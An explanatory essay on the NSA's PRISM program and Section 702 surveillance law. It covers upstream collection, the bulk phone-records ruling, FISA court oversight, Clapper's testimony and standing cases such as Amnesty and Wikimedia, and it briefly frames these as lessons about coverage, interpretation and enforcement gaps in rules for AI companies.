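# What the PRISM disclosures and later surveillance-law enforcement show about how weakly enforced AI rules fail

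## What was PRISM, and what law governed it?

PRISM was a program in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, used legal orders to obtain the communications of chosen foreign targets from US internet companies. It began in 2007 and stayed secret until June 2013, when newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. From 2008 its legal basis was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added to let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The section also included privacy safeguards for Americans whose messages would be collected in the process.

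### The publication of June 2013

The Guardian and the Washington Post broke the story on 6 June 2013. Their reports are among the winning entries for the 2014 Pulitzer Prize for public service: Glenn Greenwald and Ewen MacAskill's in the Pulitzer Prizes' *The Guardian US* (2014), and Barton Gellman and Laura Poitras's in the Pulitzer Prizes' *The Washington Post* (2014). The reporters worked from 41 briefing slides, dated April 2013, written at the NSA for its own staff. The slides listed nine companies in the order they joined: Microsoft (2007), Yahoo (2008), Google, Facebook and PalTalk (2009), YouTube (2010), Skype and AOL (2011), and Apple (2012). The Guardian reported that Microsoft joined in December 2007, while the Post reported May 2007. The December date fits the law better, because Congress had passed no statute for this kind of collection before August 2007.

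The slides' claim that collection came "directly from the servers" of the nine companies alarmed people most, and both papers led with it. The companies denied it. Google said it had no back door for the government, and Facebook and Yahoo said they gave no direct access. Microsoft said it handed over data only under binding orders about specific accounts. Apple's spokesman said he had never heard of PRISM.

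The slides and the denials probably conflict less than they seem to. Gellman and Poitras suggested that the NSA author had been imprecise, since another classified document described staff sending instructions to "equipment installed at company-controlled locations", which is different from accessing a company's servers directly. On 8 June James Clapper, who oversaw the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, released a fact sheet on Section 702, which Lawfare reprinted as *DNI Statement on "Facts on the Collection of Intelligence"* (2013). Clapper called PRISM an internal government computer system and said that companies supplied the data knowingly, under written directives.

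Clapper had an obvious interest in giving that account. But the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) described the mechanism in much the same way. It came from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency whose members received classified briefings. So the Guardian's original claim that the NSA could "unilaterally seize" messages from the servers has not held up well. The companies' denials were also narrower than they sounded. None of these companies denied obeying secret orders about particular accounts, and a company could honestly not know the name PRISM, which the government used internally.

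### How the law came to allow it

Congress passed the original Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, after a Senate committee found that the executive branch was spying on people in the United States for their political views. The act set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which now has eleven federal judges and meets in secret. To wiretap people inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government had to show the court probable cause that each target was a foreign power or its agent.

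After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorized collection outside that system. After the press exposed it in 2005, the administration sought the surveillance court's approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) traces what followed. In January 2007 the court let the government decide who had links to al-Qaeda. In May, when the order came up for renewal, the court withdrew that power, and officials again had to seek approval for every target. They complained of an "intelligence gap", and Congress responded by passing the Protect America Act in August 2007, a temporary law that expired the following February, and then Section 702 in July 2008.

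The important change under Section 702 was that judges approved a program, for up to a year at a time, and officials picked the targets. The NSA slides give the practical reason, which is that there were too many email accounts to seek an order for each. Congress also attached a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress renewed the section in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time only until 20 April 2026, and the section lapsed that year.

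### From certification to search

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence signed one or more certifications, which set out the purposes and procedures for collection. A certification named categories of foreign intelligence, not individual targets. By 2025 there were four certifications, one each for foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, newly, the international drug trade. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Director's office (ODNI), explains the rules that came with each certification. Targeting procedures governed whom analysts could target. Minimization procedures governed what agencies could keep and pass on. Querying procedures, which Congress has required since 2018, governed how staff could search what they already held.

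The package then went to the surveillance court. The judges reviewed whether the procedures met the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and how well the agencies had followed earlier versions. They were not asked about any particular person. On 20 February 2025 the court rejected the first version of the drug-trade certification because the rules for the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) did not spell out the statute's stricter test for information about Americans. Such information must be *necessary* to a foreign intelligence purpose, while information about foreigners need only relate to one. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved them on 9 April.

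After approval, an analyst could choose a target, such as a hypothetical arms broker in a foreign capital who used an American webmail service. The analyst had to reasonably believe that the broker was outside the United States and was not a "US person", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and most American companies and associations. The account also had to be likely to yield information covered by one of the certifications. The analyst had to write down the facts behind these judgments, but did not have to show probable cause that the broker was an agent of a foreign power. Gellman and Poitras reported in 2013 that the search terms had to produce only 51 percent confidence that a target was foreign, which they called "not a very stringent test". Justice Department lawyers reviewed every NSA targeting decision, but only after it was made.

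The broker's email address now became a selector, the agencies' word for an address or phone number whose communications they collect. The government sent the webmail company a written directive compelling it to help. A company that complied had immunity from lawsuits. If it refused, the Justice Department could ask the surveillance court to order it to comply. In practice, companies could delay somewhat. Apple stayed out for about five years after Microsoft joined, for reasons the Post's reporters could not establish.

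The company then handed over the messages to and from that address. The NSA received them and passed a portion to the CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The FBI's portion was small because it could receive data only on targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. Those were about 3 percent of all targets in 2025, according to ODNI's figures.

After delivery, the messages were stored in agency databases, where staff could search them. Each search, or query, had to be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. An analyst might search for the name of the broker's business partner in a third country, or for the email address of someone in Ohio. The second search is a US-person query, because its search term identifies an American. Defenders of these queries point out that they bring in no new data. Critics reply that the government is reading an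 American's correspondence without a warrant. In December 2012, two members of the Senate intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, were already calling this a "back-door search loophole".

### Americans in the data

Suppose an American dentist writes to the broker about buying a boat. The government is not allowed to target the dentist, but it gets the email anyway because the email is in the broker's inbox. This is called incidental collection, which means gathering Americans' messages because they were in contact with a foreign target. It does not break the rules, and it is an expected result of collecting anyone's mail.

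The government gets only the dentist's messages to and from a target. Partly for that reason, all of PCLOB's members agreed in 2014 that the program would be a poor tool for watching political activists. The board's staff repeated that judgment in PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

There is no official figure for how many Americans this surveillance affects. Wyden asked the NSA for an estimate several times before 2013. Its director, Keith Alexander, insisted that there was no way to find out, and an inspector general eventually wrote back that making the estimate would violate Americans' privacy. Fortune (2023) reported that the agencies were still not keeping data on this ten years later, when PCLOB reviewed the program again.

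Snowden leaked a large cache of intercepted conversations to the Washington Post, and it provides the closest thing to a measurement of how often the NSA collected Americans' messages. After the paper's reporters had worked on the cache for four months, Gellman's *In NSA-intercepted data, those not targeted far outnumber the foreigners who are* reported that nine in ten of the account holders were not targets. Nearly half of the files held names, addresses or other details that the NSA had marked as belonging to Americans. The nine-in-ten figure is less startling than it looks, because anyone's inbox holds mail from far more than nine people, and many of the bystanders were foreigners. One cache can't yield a national total, but this one makes it hard to treat Americans' messages as a rare by-product.

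The safeguard for people like the dentist is minimization, a set of rules on how the agencies collect, keep, use and share information about Americans. In practice, the rules matter mostly after collection. If an NSA analyst writes a report on the broker, the dentist normally appears in it as "a U.S. person", a practice officials call masking. A reader with a need to know can ask for the name. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities on request in 2025, up from 12,873 the year before, an increase ODNI attributes to a single report about foreign hackers and US infrastructure. As Clapper summarized the rules, agencies could also share information about an American if it was necessary to understand foreign intelligence, was evidence of a crime, or indicated a threat of death or serious injury.

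PCLOB found in 2014 that, despite minimization, Americans' communications generally stayed in the databases until a retention limit ran out, even when they had no intelligence value. The boat email would probably have stayed there for years. The finding did not apply to messages collected by mistake.

### What PRISM was not

The NSA also used Section 702 for upstream collection, which took traffic from the companies that run the internet's backbone rather than from webmail and chat services. Officials have since renamed PRISM "downstream" collection. Upstream also took in phone calls, and only the NSA saw the raw results. PRISM collected messages to or from a selector, while upstream could also pick up messages that only mentioned one, and whole bundles of messages when only one concerned a target. In 2017 the government stopped collecting messages that only mentioned a target, and Congress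 banned the practice outright in 2024.

The phone-records program rested on a different law, the "business records" provision of the Patriot Act, and collected the numbers, times and lengths of Americans' calls in bulk, but not their content. People have often confused it with PRISM because the Guardian exposed it a day earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *NSA Surveillance Leaks* distinguishes the two. The difference matters for judging the law because PRISM collected the content of messages but started from a chosen foreign target, while the phone program collected records without first choosing targets.

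### How large it was

In 2012 the NSA issued 24,005 intelligence reports based on PRISM, 27 percent more than in 2011. According to the slides, nearly one in seven of the agency's reports used PRISM data, and 98 percent of PRISM's output came from Yahoo, Google and Microsoft. Section 702 as a whole has since become more central to American intelligence. In 2025, according to PCLOB's staff, information from it went into 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary.

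ODNI estimates that Section 702 had 268,590 targets in 2023, 291,824 in 2024 and 349,823 in 2025, a rise of 30 percent in two years. The traditional route, which requires probable cause and an individual court order, covered an estimated 606 targets in 2025. The 2025 figure for Section 702 covers upstream collection as well as PRISM. It may overstate the number of people targeted, because ODNI counts each selector as a separate target unless the agencies know that several belong to one user. It also leaves out people who wrote to a target but were not targets themselves.

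### Three ways for a rule to fail

People often say the law failed in the PRISM affair. That can mean at least three things, all of which apply to a company that trains AI models as well as to an intelligence agency.

A **coverage gap** is harmful conduct that the law does not reach at all. A park bans cars, and motorbikes tear up the grass.

An **interpretation gap** occurs when officials or companies read a rule, often in secret, as permitting what its words seem to forbid. For example, a park might ban all vehicles, but its manager decides in a private memo that delivery vans are not vehicles. Wyden and Udall described something like this in a 2012 letter to the attorney general, which warned of a "significant gap" between what Americans thought the law allowed and what the government secretly claimed it allowed, though they were writing about the phone records, not PRISM.

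An **enforcement gap** exists when someone breaks a rule and nobody detects, stops or punishes the breach. For example, a park bans all vehicles but has no warden, and vans cut through it every night.

These failures need different repairs. Heavier fines do nothing about motorbikes that no rule mentions, and little about a manager who sincerely believes the memo. Real cases can be harder to sort than the vans. When the NSA stores the dentist's email, a critic may see a coverage gap because the law never required a warrant for it, while an official will see the statute working as Congress wrote it. Neither is describing a broken rule. If an FBI agent later searches the database for the dentist out of curiosity, the agent breaks a rule, and if no one notices, there is an enforcement gap.

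## Did the agencies break the law, or did the law allow what they did?

The answer differs by program. Almost every official assessment since the leaks has found PRISM lawful. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the bulk collection of phone records was unlawful, although the surveillance court had been secretly approving it for nine years. Upstream collection was lawful in its general design, but for about three years the NSA used it to gather messages that the surveillance court did not know its approvals covered. The explanation that sound rules failed because they were not enforced therefore fits upstream collection fairly well, the phone records only in part, and PRISM hardly at all.

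### PRISM and the people the law left out

PCLOB based its 2014 view of PRISM mainly on the statute, which expressly authorized this kind of collection from foreign targets. The harder question was how the law treated Americans who communicated with those targets. The board pointed out that Congress had banned targeting Americans but not incidentally collecting their messages, and had told the agencies to minimize what they acquired about Americans, not to eliminate it. The Senate intelligence committee made the same argument in 2012, writing that no one can collect a person's communications without also learning about the people that person talks to.

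The constitutional question was harder, because the Fourth Amendment normally requires a warrant for a wiretap inside the United States. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not cover a search of a foreigner's home abroad, and the board concluded that PRISM's targets had no Fourth Amendment rights either, so it considered only the interests of the Americans they wrote to. Lower courts had long recognized an exception to the warrant requirement for foreign intelligence, but the Supreme Court had never ruled on it, and the older cases concerned narrower surveillance, such as wiretaps of foreign agents that the attorney general had directly approved. Even without a warrant, a search must be reasonable, so the board weighed the program's value against its intrusions on privacy.

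The board found the core of the program lawful but warned that some features pushed the whole program "close to the line of constitutional reasonableness". These features were the collection of an unknown and perhaps large number of Americans' messages, the upstream collection of messages that merely mentioned a target, and the searches for particular Americans.

Appeals courts have since been more comfortable with incidental collection. PCLOB's staff noted in 2026 that all three circuits to consider it, the Second, Ninth and Tenth, had held that it is reasonable and needs no warrant. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit reasoned that messages between terrorists abroad and people inside the United States matter at least as much as messages among the terrorists themselves. These judges saw collecting such messages, which troubles PRISM's critics, as part of the program's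 purpose. The circuits' agreement concerns collection, though, and FBI searches of the collected data have a much worse record.

Foreigners abroad had almost no legal protection to enforce. If the NSA wanted a Brazilian engineer's emails because they might contain information about a foreign government, it could read them without breaking any rule. The engineer had no constitutional claim, and the minimization rules were written mainly for Americans. The engineer's main protection was the limits of the certified categories, which were wide.

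By the government's figures, the NSA and FBI almost always followed the rules on choosing targets. PCLOB's staff put the NSA's compliance with its targeting procedures at 99.82 percent or better from 2021 through 2024, and the FBI's at 99.96 percent or better. Rachel Brand (2016), one of the board's members, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Section 702 was a targeted program, not a bulk one, and that seems right about PRISM. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would have changed very little for the engineer, so anyone who thinks the engineer deserved better is objecting to a gap in what Congress chose to cover.

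### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every phone call

PCLOB was less sure about the messages that only mentioned a target. The statute neither allowed nor forbade collecting them, and the board called the NSA's reading "permissible", partly because the equipment could not easily avoid collecting them. That reading modestly stretched a law that was silent on the question, while the phone-records program relied on stretching a word Congress had written much further.

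The program relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The law's 1998 version let the FBI obtain certain business records only if specific facts suggested that the person they concerned was a foreign power or its agent. The Patriot Act extended the law to "any tangible things", and by 2006 the government had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the things were "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than a threat assessment)". In May 2006 the surveillance court accepted that all of a phone company's call records, delivered daily, met this test. Each order lasted 90 days, and by early 2015 the court had renewed the program 41 times.

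The fullest public account of the government's reasoning is Judge Gerard Lynch's (2015) opinion in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*, the Second Circuit ruling that rejected it. Courts let grand juries demand large numbers of documents to find the few that matter. The NSA wanted to trace a suspect's contacts, and their contacts, which it could do only with a complete set of records. Because some of those records would eventually prove relevant, the government treated them all as relevant now. Its applications listed many terrorist groups and declared the records relevant to investigating all of them. Lynch quoted PCLOB's summary that "essentially all telephone records are relevant to essentially all international terrorism investigations".

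The court did limit how the NSA could search the records. Staff could start only from a phone number that they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, and could then follow its contacts outward for three steps, or "hops". This was still generous, because if every number had a hundred contacts and none overlapped, the third hop alone would reach a million people.

Lynch's main objection was that records have to be relevant to something specific. Congress had written "relevant to an authorized investigation", and the government never named the investigation. The grand jury cases gave the government little support. In one of the broadest, prosecutors obtained more than two years of records from Western Union's main agent in Kansas City, covering every money order above $1,000. In another, they obtained a doctor's patient files going back at least seven years. Both demands were very large,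 but each concerned a particular business over a set period. The phone orders covered nearly everyone's calls, including calls not yet made.

Congress had barred agents from using Section 215 for threat assessments, which are inquiries the FBI may open without any specific facts. This further weakened the government's position, because storing records of every call in case an inquiry came along was even further from an investigation. Lynch also saw no limit to the government's argument, since it would also let the government stockpile everyone's financial records, medical records and email data.

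The government's fallback argument was that Congress had endorsed this reading by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Courts sometimes infer approval in this way. But in 2010 members could learn of the program only by reading a classified paper in a secure room, without their staff, and in 2011 the House intelligence committee did not share the paper with other members. Lynch concluded that Congress could not have ratified a program that the public and many members knew nothing about.

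Better auditing would not have closed this gap, because an auditor would have checked the NSA against court orders that required phone companies to hand over everything. The program also had an enforcement gap. In 2009 the surveillance court learned that the NSA had routinely searched the records using numbers that did not meet the suspicion test. The court found that staff had broken this rule so often that it had "never functioned effectively". For about three years, the NSA had largely failed to follow the limit that was arguably the best reason to tolerate such a broad reading of "relevant".

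The program took a long time to end. In December 2013 William Pauley, a federal district judge in Manhattan, upheld it in a ruling that the appeals court later voided, according to the American Society of International Law. The next month PCLOB concluded that the program "lacked a viable legal foundation", as quoted by PBS. President Barack Obama also cut the three hops to two that month and had judges approve each starting number. Lynch's ruling came on 7 May 2015, but he and his colleagues declined to order an immediate halt because Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June and Congress was already debating its replacement.

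Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection of phone records after a 180-day transition. The surveillance court let the NSA restart the program for that period, over the objections of the ACLU, the civil liberties group that had brought the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*, the Second Circuit again refused to stop the program in October, this time because Congress had meant it to continue through the transition. Lynch still took some satisfaction from the new law, writing in a passage reproduced by the surveillance blog emptywheel (2015) that Congress had "endorsed our understanding of the key term 'relevance'". The collection ended in late November 2015, more than six months after the appeals court had held it unlawful.

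### The messages the surveillance court did not know about

Upstream equipment scanned internet traffic for selectors. Since 2006, the government had told the surveillance court that the equipment picked up individual messages that were to or from a target, or that mentioned a target in specified ways. In a letter to the court on 2 May 2011, it disclosed that the equipment took whole "transactions", bundles of data that can hold several messages.

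Suppose a webmail service sends a user in Denver a screen of twelve messages in one bundle, one of which mentions the arms broker's address. If the bundle crossed an international link the NSA was monitoring, the agency could get all twelve messages, including a note from the user's sister in Ohio. The court understood that PRISM did not collect transactions.

After the judges pressed for numbers, the NSA manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 of the roughly 13.25 million transactions it had collected in six months. About a tenth (5,081) held more than one message. Ten of those included a wholly domestic message, meaning one whose sender and intended recipients were all in the United States. From this, the NSA estimated that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 multi-message transactions containing a wholly domestic message each year.

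The larger number came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The NSA gave no estimate for single-message transactions, but said that domestic messages should be no more common in them than in transactions with several messages. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011, Judge John Bates therefore applied the sample's rate, ten in 5,081 or 0.197 percent, to about 11.9 million single-message transactions, which gave some 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or 46,000 a year. When the government declassified the opinion in August 2013, The Japan Times (2013) reported that the NSA may have been collecting as many as 56,000 domestic communications a year, which is the 46,000 plus the upper estimate for transactions with several messages. This total, the best-known number from the opinion, is a rough ceiling based on ten items in a sample.

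Upstream collection supplied only about 9 percent of the more than 250 million internet communications the NSA was collecting each year under Section 702. The government stressed that such proportions were small. Bates accepted this, but replied that tens of thousands of protected messages a year, from people with no connection to a target, was still a very large number.

Bates found that the NSA's targeting procedures complied with the statute, even though the agency had, in his words, "circumvented the spirit" of it. The government argued that it had collected domestic messages unintentionally because its filters had failed. Bates rejected this argument because the equipment was working as designed and the NSA now knew what it would collect. But the statute forbade only the intentional collection of messages *known at the time* to be domestic, and the equipment could not tell which messages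 were domestic as it collected them. Under that rule, a filter that could not recognize domestic messages was easier to defend than a better one would have been.

The violation was in how the NSA handled the bundles after collecting them. The agency proposed to keep most of them for at least five years, and its analysts had to delete only those in which they recognized a wholly domestic message. They did not have to look for other Americans' messages in the same bundle. Bates held that these procedures violated both the statute's minimization requirement and the Fourth Amendment.

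Bates was angrier about the history. The NSA had been collecting transactions since before the court first approved Section 702 procedures in 2008, so for three years the judges had approved a program that differed from the one the NSA was running. Until the hand count, the government had said that the NSA had never found a wholly domestic message in its upstream data. Bates wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major program. The first concerned the phone-record searches, and the second concerned bulk records of internet traffic, almost all of which included some data the court had not authorized.

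Bates gave the government 30 days to fix the problem or stop collecting the bundles in question, and the government chose to fix it. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 2012, the NSA moved the riskiest bundles into a separate store, and specially trained analysts had to clear each one before it could go into general use. The agency also cut the normal retention period for upstream data from five years to two. The court approved these rules on 30 November 2011, and collection continued throughout. In April 2012 the NSA said it would also delete the upstream data gathered before the new rules that it could still identify.

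Federal law makes it a crime to use information from electronic surveillance while knowing, or having reason to know, that no statute authorized the surveillance. Bates had asked whether that law applied, and the government argued that it did not. After the deletions, the court found it unnecessary to decide. The court did enforce the rules, since a judge found a violation and obtained both new rules and the deletions, but enforcement came three years late and neither opinion imposed a penalty.

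The episode is also a reason to be careful with compliance percentages. PCLOB reported in 2014 that the incident rate under Section 702 had been well below one percent since the program began, a period that includes all three of these years. To get that rate, the government divided the number of incidents by the average number of selectors under collection. More than half of the incidents in one reporting period were late notices to overseers. A single design flaw that swept in tens of thousands of messages would barely change the rate. The board described other faults of this kind, including a period of over a year when checks for whether targets had entered the United States were incomplete, or missing for some selectors.

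### What approval by three branches is worth

Officials have usually answered such criticism by pointing to who approved the programs. PCLOB's staff wrote in 2026 that all three branches of government scrutinize Section 702. The government could make a similar argument about the phone records, since the executive branch proposed the program, judges renewed it dozens of times, and Congress twice extended the law behind it. This argument has force. An NSA employee who followed a judge's order in 2010 did not break the law in any ordinary sense, and an agency can't plan around how a later court might read a word. Pauley, an outside judge, accepted the government's reading, and even Lynch called the reasons for secrecy understandable. PCLOB found no evidence of intentional abuse of Section 702.

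Critics reply that such legality means little if outsiders can't know how the law has been interpreted. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSA Surveillance and the Failure of Intelligence Oversight* (2013) called the secret bulk collection "a historic failure of intelligence oversight". The law professor Emily Berman, in *Reimagining Surveillance Law* (2023), argues that it can be hard even to identify the rules the government should follow, because most of the surveillance court's decisions stay secret. She accepts that most violations were inadvertent, but thinks a system isn't effective if people acting in good faith regularly break its rules. She attributes some of the fault to a deliberate policy of using every power to its limit. Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA after the 2001 attacks, liked to talk of getting "chalk dust" on the agency's cleats, like a player running along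 the edge of the field.

Whether approval answers the critics depends a good deal on what the people who gave it knew. Congress passed Section 702 after a public debate, and its text set out the basic structure of PRISM, so the officials' defense of PRISM is strong. The defense is much weaker for the phone records, because the judges knew what they were authorizing but normally heard only the government's side, and most of Congress knew little about the program. It almost completely fails for the upstream bundles, because the court had approved an incorrect description of them.

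Lynch had left Congress free to authorize bulk collection of phone records if it did so explicitly, but when Congress finally debated the question in public, it banned the practice.

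## Who could detect and stop a violation?

Several bodies could stop the NSA or the FBI, but nearly all of them relied on those agencies to tell them when something was wrong. The surveillance court could refuse a certification, Congress could repeal the law, and ordinary judges could strike it down. Only the agencies and the Justice Department routinely looked inside the databases, so the system depended largely on self-reporting.

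### The surveillance court

The surveillance court had the strongest everyday powers. It could reject a certification, make the government rewrite its procedures, or demand compliance reports. PCLOB's staff wrote in 2026 that it had often used these powers. But it had no investigators of its own, and for most of its history it heard only from the government. Outside lawyers have joined some cases since 2015 and must now take part in the yearly review.

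Berman explains why one-sided information is especially harmful when a judge approves a whole program. A judge reviewing a wiretap considers one person at one time. Under Section 702, the judge must decide whether the entire arrangement is reasonable, and its parts depend on one another. For example, broader collection may require stricter rules for using the data. If the government describes one part wrongly, the judge may approve an arrangement that is too weak overall, as happened with the upstream bundles.

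Berman also found that the agencies often took months or even years to tell the court about a problem they had discovered. When the judges learned of one, they usually asked for more training or paperwork and let the program continue. For example, the FBI was supposed to set up a separate team to screen out messages between lawyers and clients when a surveillance target faced criminal charges. The court learned in 2014 that the FBI had often failed to do this, and was still concerned about it in 2016.

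Berman also points out that the court kept reauthorizing the upstream collection of messages that merely mentioned a target, even when the NSA clearly could not do it within the rules, and that the NSA itself ended the practice. This may somewhat understate the judges' role, since the NSA decided to stop in early 2017, while the court was delaying the yearly approval because of violations.

Approving each target individually does not solve the information problem either. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Its application described Page's contacts with Russian officials but left out that he had been a source for the CIA. A lawyer arguing Page's side would have had strong reason to raise this. An auditor would have had trouble finding the omission, because checking an application's statements against the file only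 exposes false ones. To find what was left out, the auditor would have to read everything else the FBI holds. The Justice Department's inspector general exposed the application's flaws in 2019.

Peter Margulies (2021), in *Searching for Accountability Under FISA*, blames regulatory capture, in which the FBI uses its better information and personal relationships to get its way with the Justice Department lawyers who should restrain it. He traces the habit to J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for almost half a century. Successive attorneys general approved most of Hoover's surveillance requests, including a wiretap on Martin Luther King Jr. The surveillance court can push the FBI and the Justice Department lawyers to argue with each other, but only if both give it accurate information. Margulies still thinks the court makes a difference and is one reason no FBI director could now rebuild the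 power Hoover had.

The public depends on the government to release the court's opinions. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Jake Laperruque (2026) accused the Trump administration of breaking the law by withholding an opinion that criticized its use of Section 702.

### Congress

Members of the intelligence committees knew more than almost anyone outside the executive branch, but they could say little of it in public. At an open hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden asked Clapper whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and when Wyden asked again, he said "Not wittingly."

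At the time, the NSA was collecting the records of nearly every American's phone calls. Wyden knew this from classified briefings, and his staff had sent Clapper the question the day before. Afterwards they gave Clapper's office a chance to correct the answer, but it did not. Wyden could not correct it himself without revealing a secret program. The Constitution would probably have protected him from prosecution if he had revealed it on the Senate floor, but the Senate could have removed him from the committee or expelled him. The false answer therefore stood for twelve weeks, until the Guardian published a leaked court order.

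Clapper then told NBC that he had answered in the "least untruthful" way he could. Later that month he wrote to the committee that his answer had been "clearly erroneous" because he had been thinking of Section 702 and had forgotten the phone records. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that he knew the answer was misleading. Lying to Congress is a crime, but prosecutors never charged him, and the five-year limit for charging him passed in March 2018.

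The exchange is the clearest example of how secrecy weakened Congress. Wyden understood the program but could not rally colleagues or voters against it, and most of his colleagues did not know enough to ask his question.

Congress has since tried to improve its own oversight. The 2024 law lets certain members and staff attend the surveillance court's proceedings, although PCLOB's staff found that current procedures limit attendance. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, adds that the Justice Department's restrictions on access are still in dispute.

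Congress's bluntest tool is to let the law expire. It did so on 12 June 2026, but the lapse is weak evidence about oversight. Masnick and Cushing's *backdoor searches*, on the technology blog Techdirt, attributes the lapse to President Trump's attempt to tie renewal to a voting bill that he could not get passed.

### Suing over secret surveillance

Ordinary courts hear both sides, so they could remedy the surveillance court's main weakness, but getting a case before them is difficult. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury of their own, which people under secret surveillance usually cannot do.

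The Supreme Court decided the leading case, *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, in February 2013, a little over three months before the leaks. The plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who talked to people abroad whom the NSA might well want to monitor. They sued in July 2008, on the day Section 702 became law. Some said they now had to fly overseas for conversations they would once have had by phone. Lynch, who later wrote the phone-records ruling, had written the appeals court opinion that let the suit proceed.

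The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs' fears depended on a chain of guesses. The government would have to target their contacts under Section 702 rather than some other power, the surveillance court would have to approve the procedures, and the NSA would have to succeed in intercepting communications that included the plaintiffs' own. The travel costs did not count, because people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they only suspect. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer thought it was common sense to expect the government to intercept these conversations, since it had both the motive and the means.

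The ruling required the plaintiffs to prove that the NSA had collected their messages, but the proof was in classified files. A lawsuit might have given them access to those files, but they could not bring one without the proof. One suggestion was for the government to tell the judge privately whether it was monitoring the plaintiffs. Alito objected that a terrorist could then sue and learn whether he was being monitored from whether the case continued. That risk is real, but under the ruling, the better the government keeps its secrets, the harder its programs are to challenge in court.

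Alito denied that the decision put Section 702 beyond challenge, partly because a company could contest a directive. Yahoo had contested one under the temporary 2007 law, but it lost in 2008 before the surveillance court's appeals court, and its name stayed secret until 2013. Companies were also poorly placed to detect violations, because they saw which addresses the government wanted but not why it had chosen them.

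Alito also said the government would have to notify criminal defendants when it used evidence from the program against them, and that they could then challenge it. The government's lawyer, Donald Verrilli, had told the justices the same thing. But the Justice Department had not been notifying defendants when the evidence came only indirectly from Section 702. After Verrilli found out, he pressed the department to change its practice, and the first defendant received a notice in October 2013. Even defendants who receive a notice learn little. Berman notes that in 2021 an appeals court refused to let one find out which surveillance techniques the government had used.

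The ACLU had standing in the phone-records case only because of Snowden's leak. The leaked order was addressed to a Verizon company, and the ACLU was a Verizon customer, so it no longer had to guess whether its records were being collected. Without the leak, the ACLU would probably have lost for lack of standing, as the plaintiffs in *Amnesty* did, and the appeals court would never have ruled on what "relevant" meant.

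In 2015 Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, and eight other organizations sued over upstream collection. Wikimedia tried to prove standing from the volume and spread of its traffic. It argued that its users exchanged more than a trillion messages with its sites each year, over every major internet link into the country, so the NSA had to be copying some of them if it monitored even one link in the way official documents described. A trial judge threw the case out, but in 2017 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived it for Wikimedia alone.

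The government then invoked the state-secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Judges sometimes dismiss the whole suit, on the theory that the government can't defend itself fairly without the secret. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit found that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing to go to trial but dismissed the case for this reason. Judge Diana Motz dissented, objecting that the government could now end a lawsuit by offering "far-fetched hypotheticals" about what its defense might be. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, so it ended after eight years without a ruling on whether upstream collection violated Wikimedia's rights.

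### The Hasbajrami ruling

Criminal cases have produced more, though slowly. In September 2011 police arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a U.S. permanent resident, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received 15 years in prison. The government told him only afterwards that some of its evidence was derived from Section 702 surveillance. A judge let him withdraw the plea but refused to exclude the evidence, and he pleaded guilty again while keeping the right to appeal.

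Hasbajrami's appeal led to the 2019 Second Circuit decision, which upheld incidental collection but was less favorable to the government on searches. *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the judges compared the stored messages to a phone that police lawfully seize during an arrest but still need a warrant to search. Looking up an American in the database was therefore a separate act under the Fourth Amendment and had to be reasonable in itself. The record did not contain enough about the searches for the court to decide whether they were reasonable, so it sent the case back to the trial court.

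In a ruling made public in January 2025, the trial court held that the searches had violated his rights. It was the first court to say that the government normally needs a warrant for a US-person query. The government relied on the foreign intelligence exception, which depends partly on whether seeking a warrant would hinder intelligence gathering. The judge found it "simply inconceivable" that seeking one would have done so here, because the searches took place over many months and nothing suggested an emergency. The judge did not examine searches that had returned no Section 702 data because he considered any violation in them harmless.

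Hasbajrami gained nothing from winning this point. The agents had followed procedures approved by the surveillance court, and in 2011 they could not have known that a later court would require a warrant. The judge therefore applied the good-faith exception, which allows prosecutors to use evidence from an illegal search if the officers reasonably believed it was legal. The exception is fair to individual agents, but it left Hasbajrami without a remedy for a 2011 constitutional violation that took more than thirteen years to produce a ruling.

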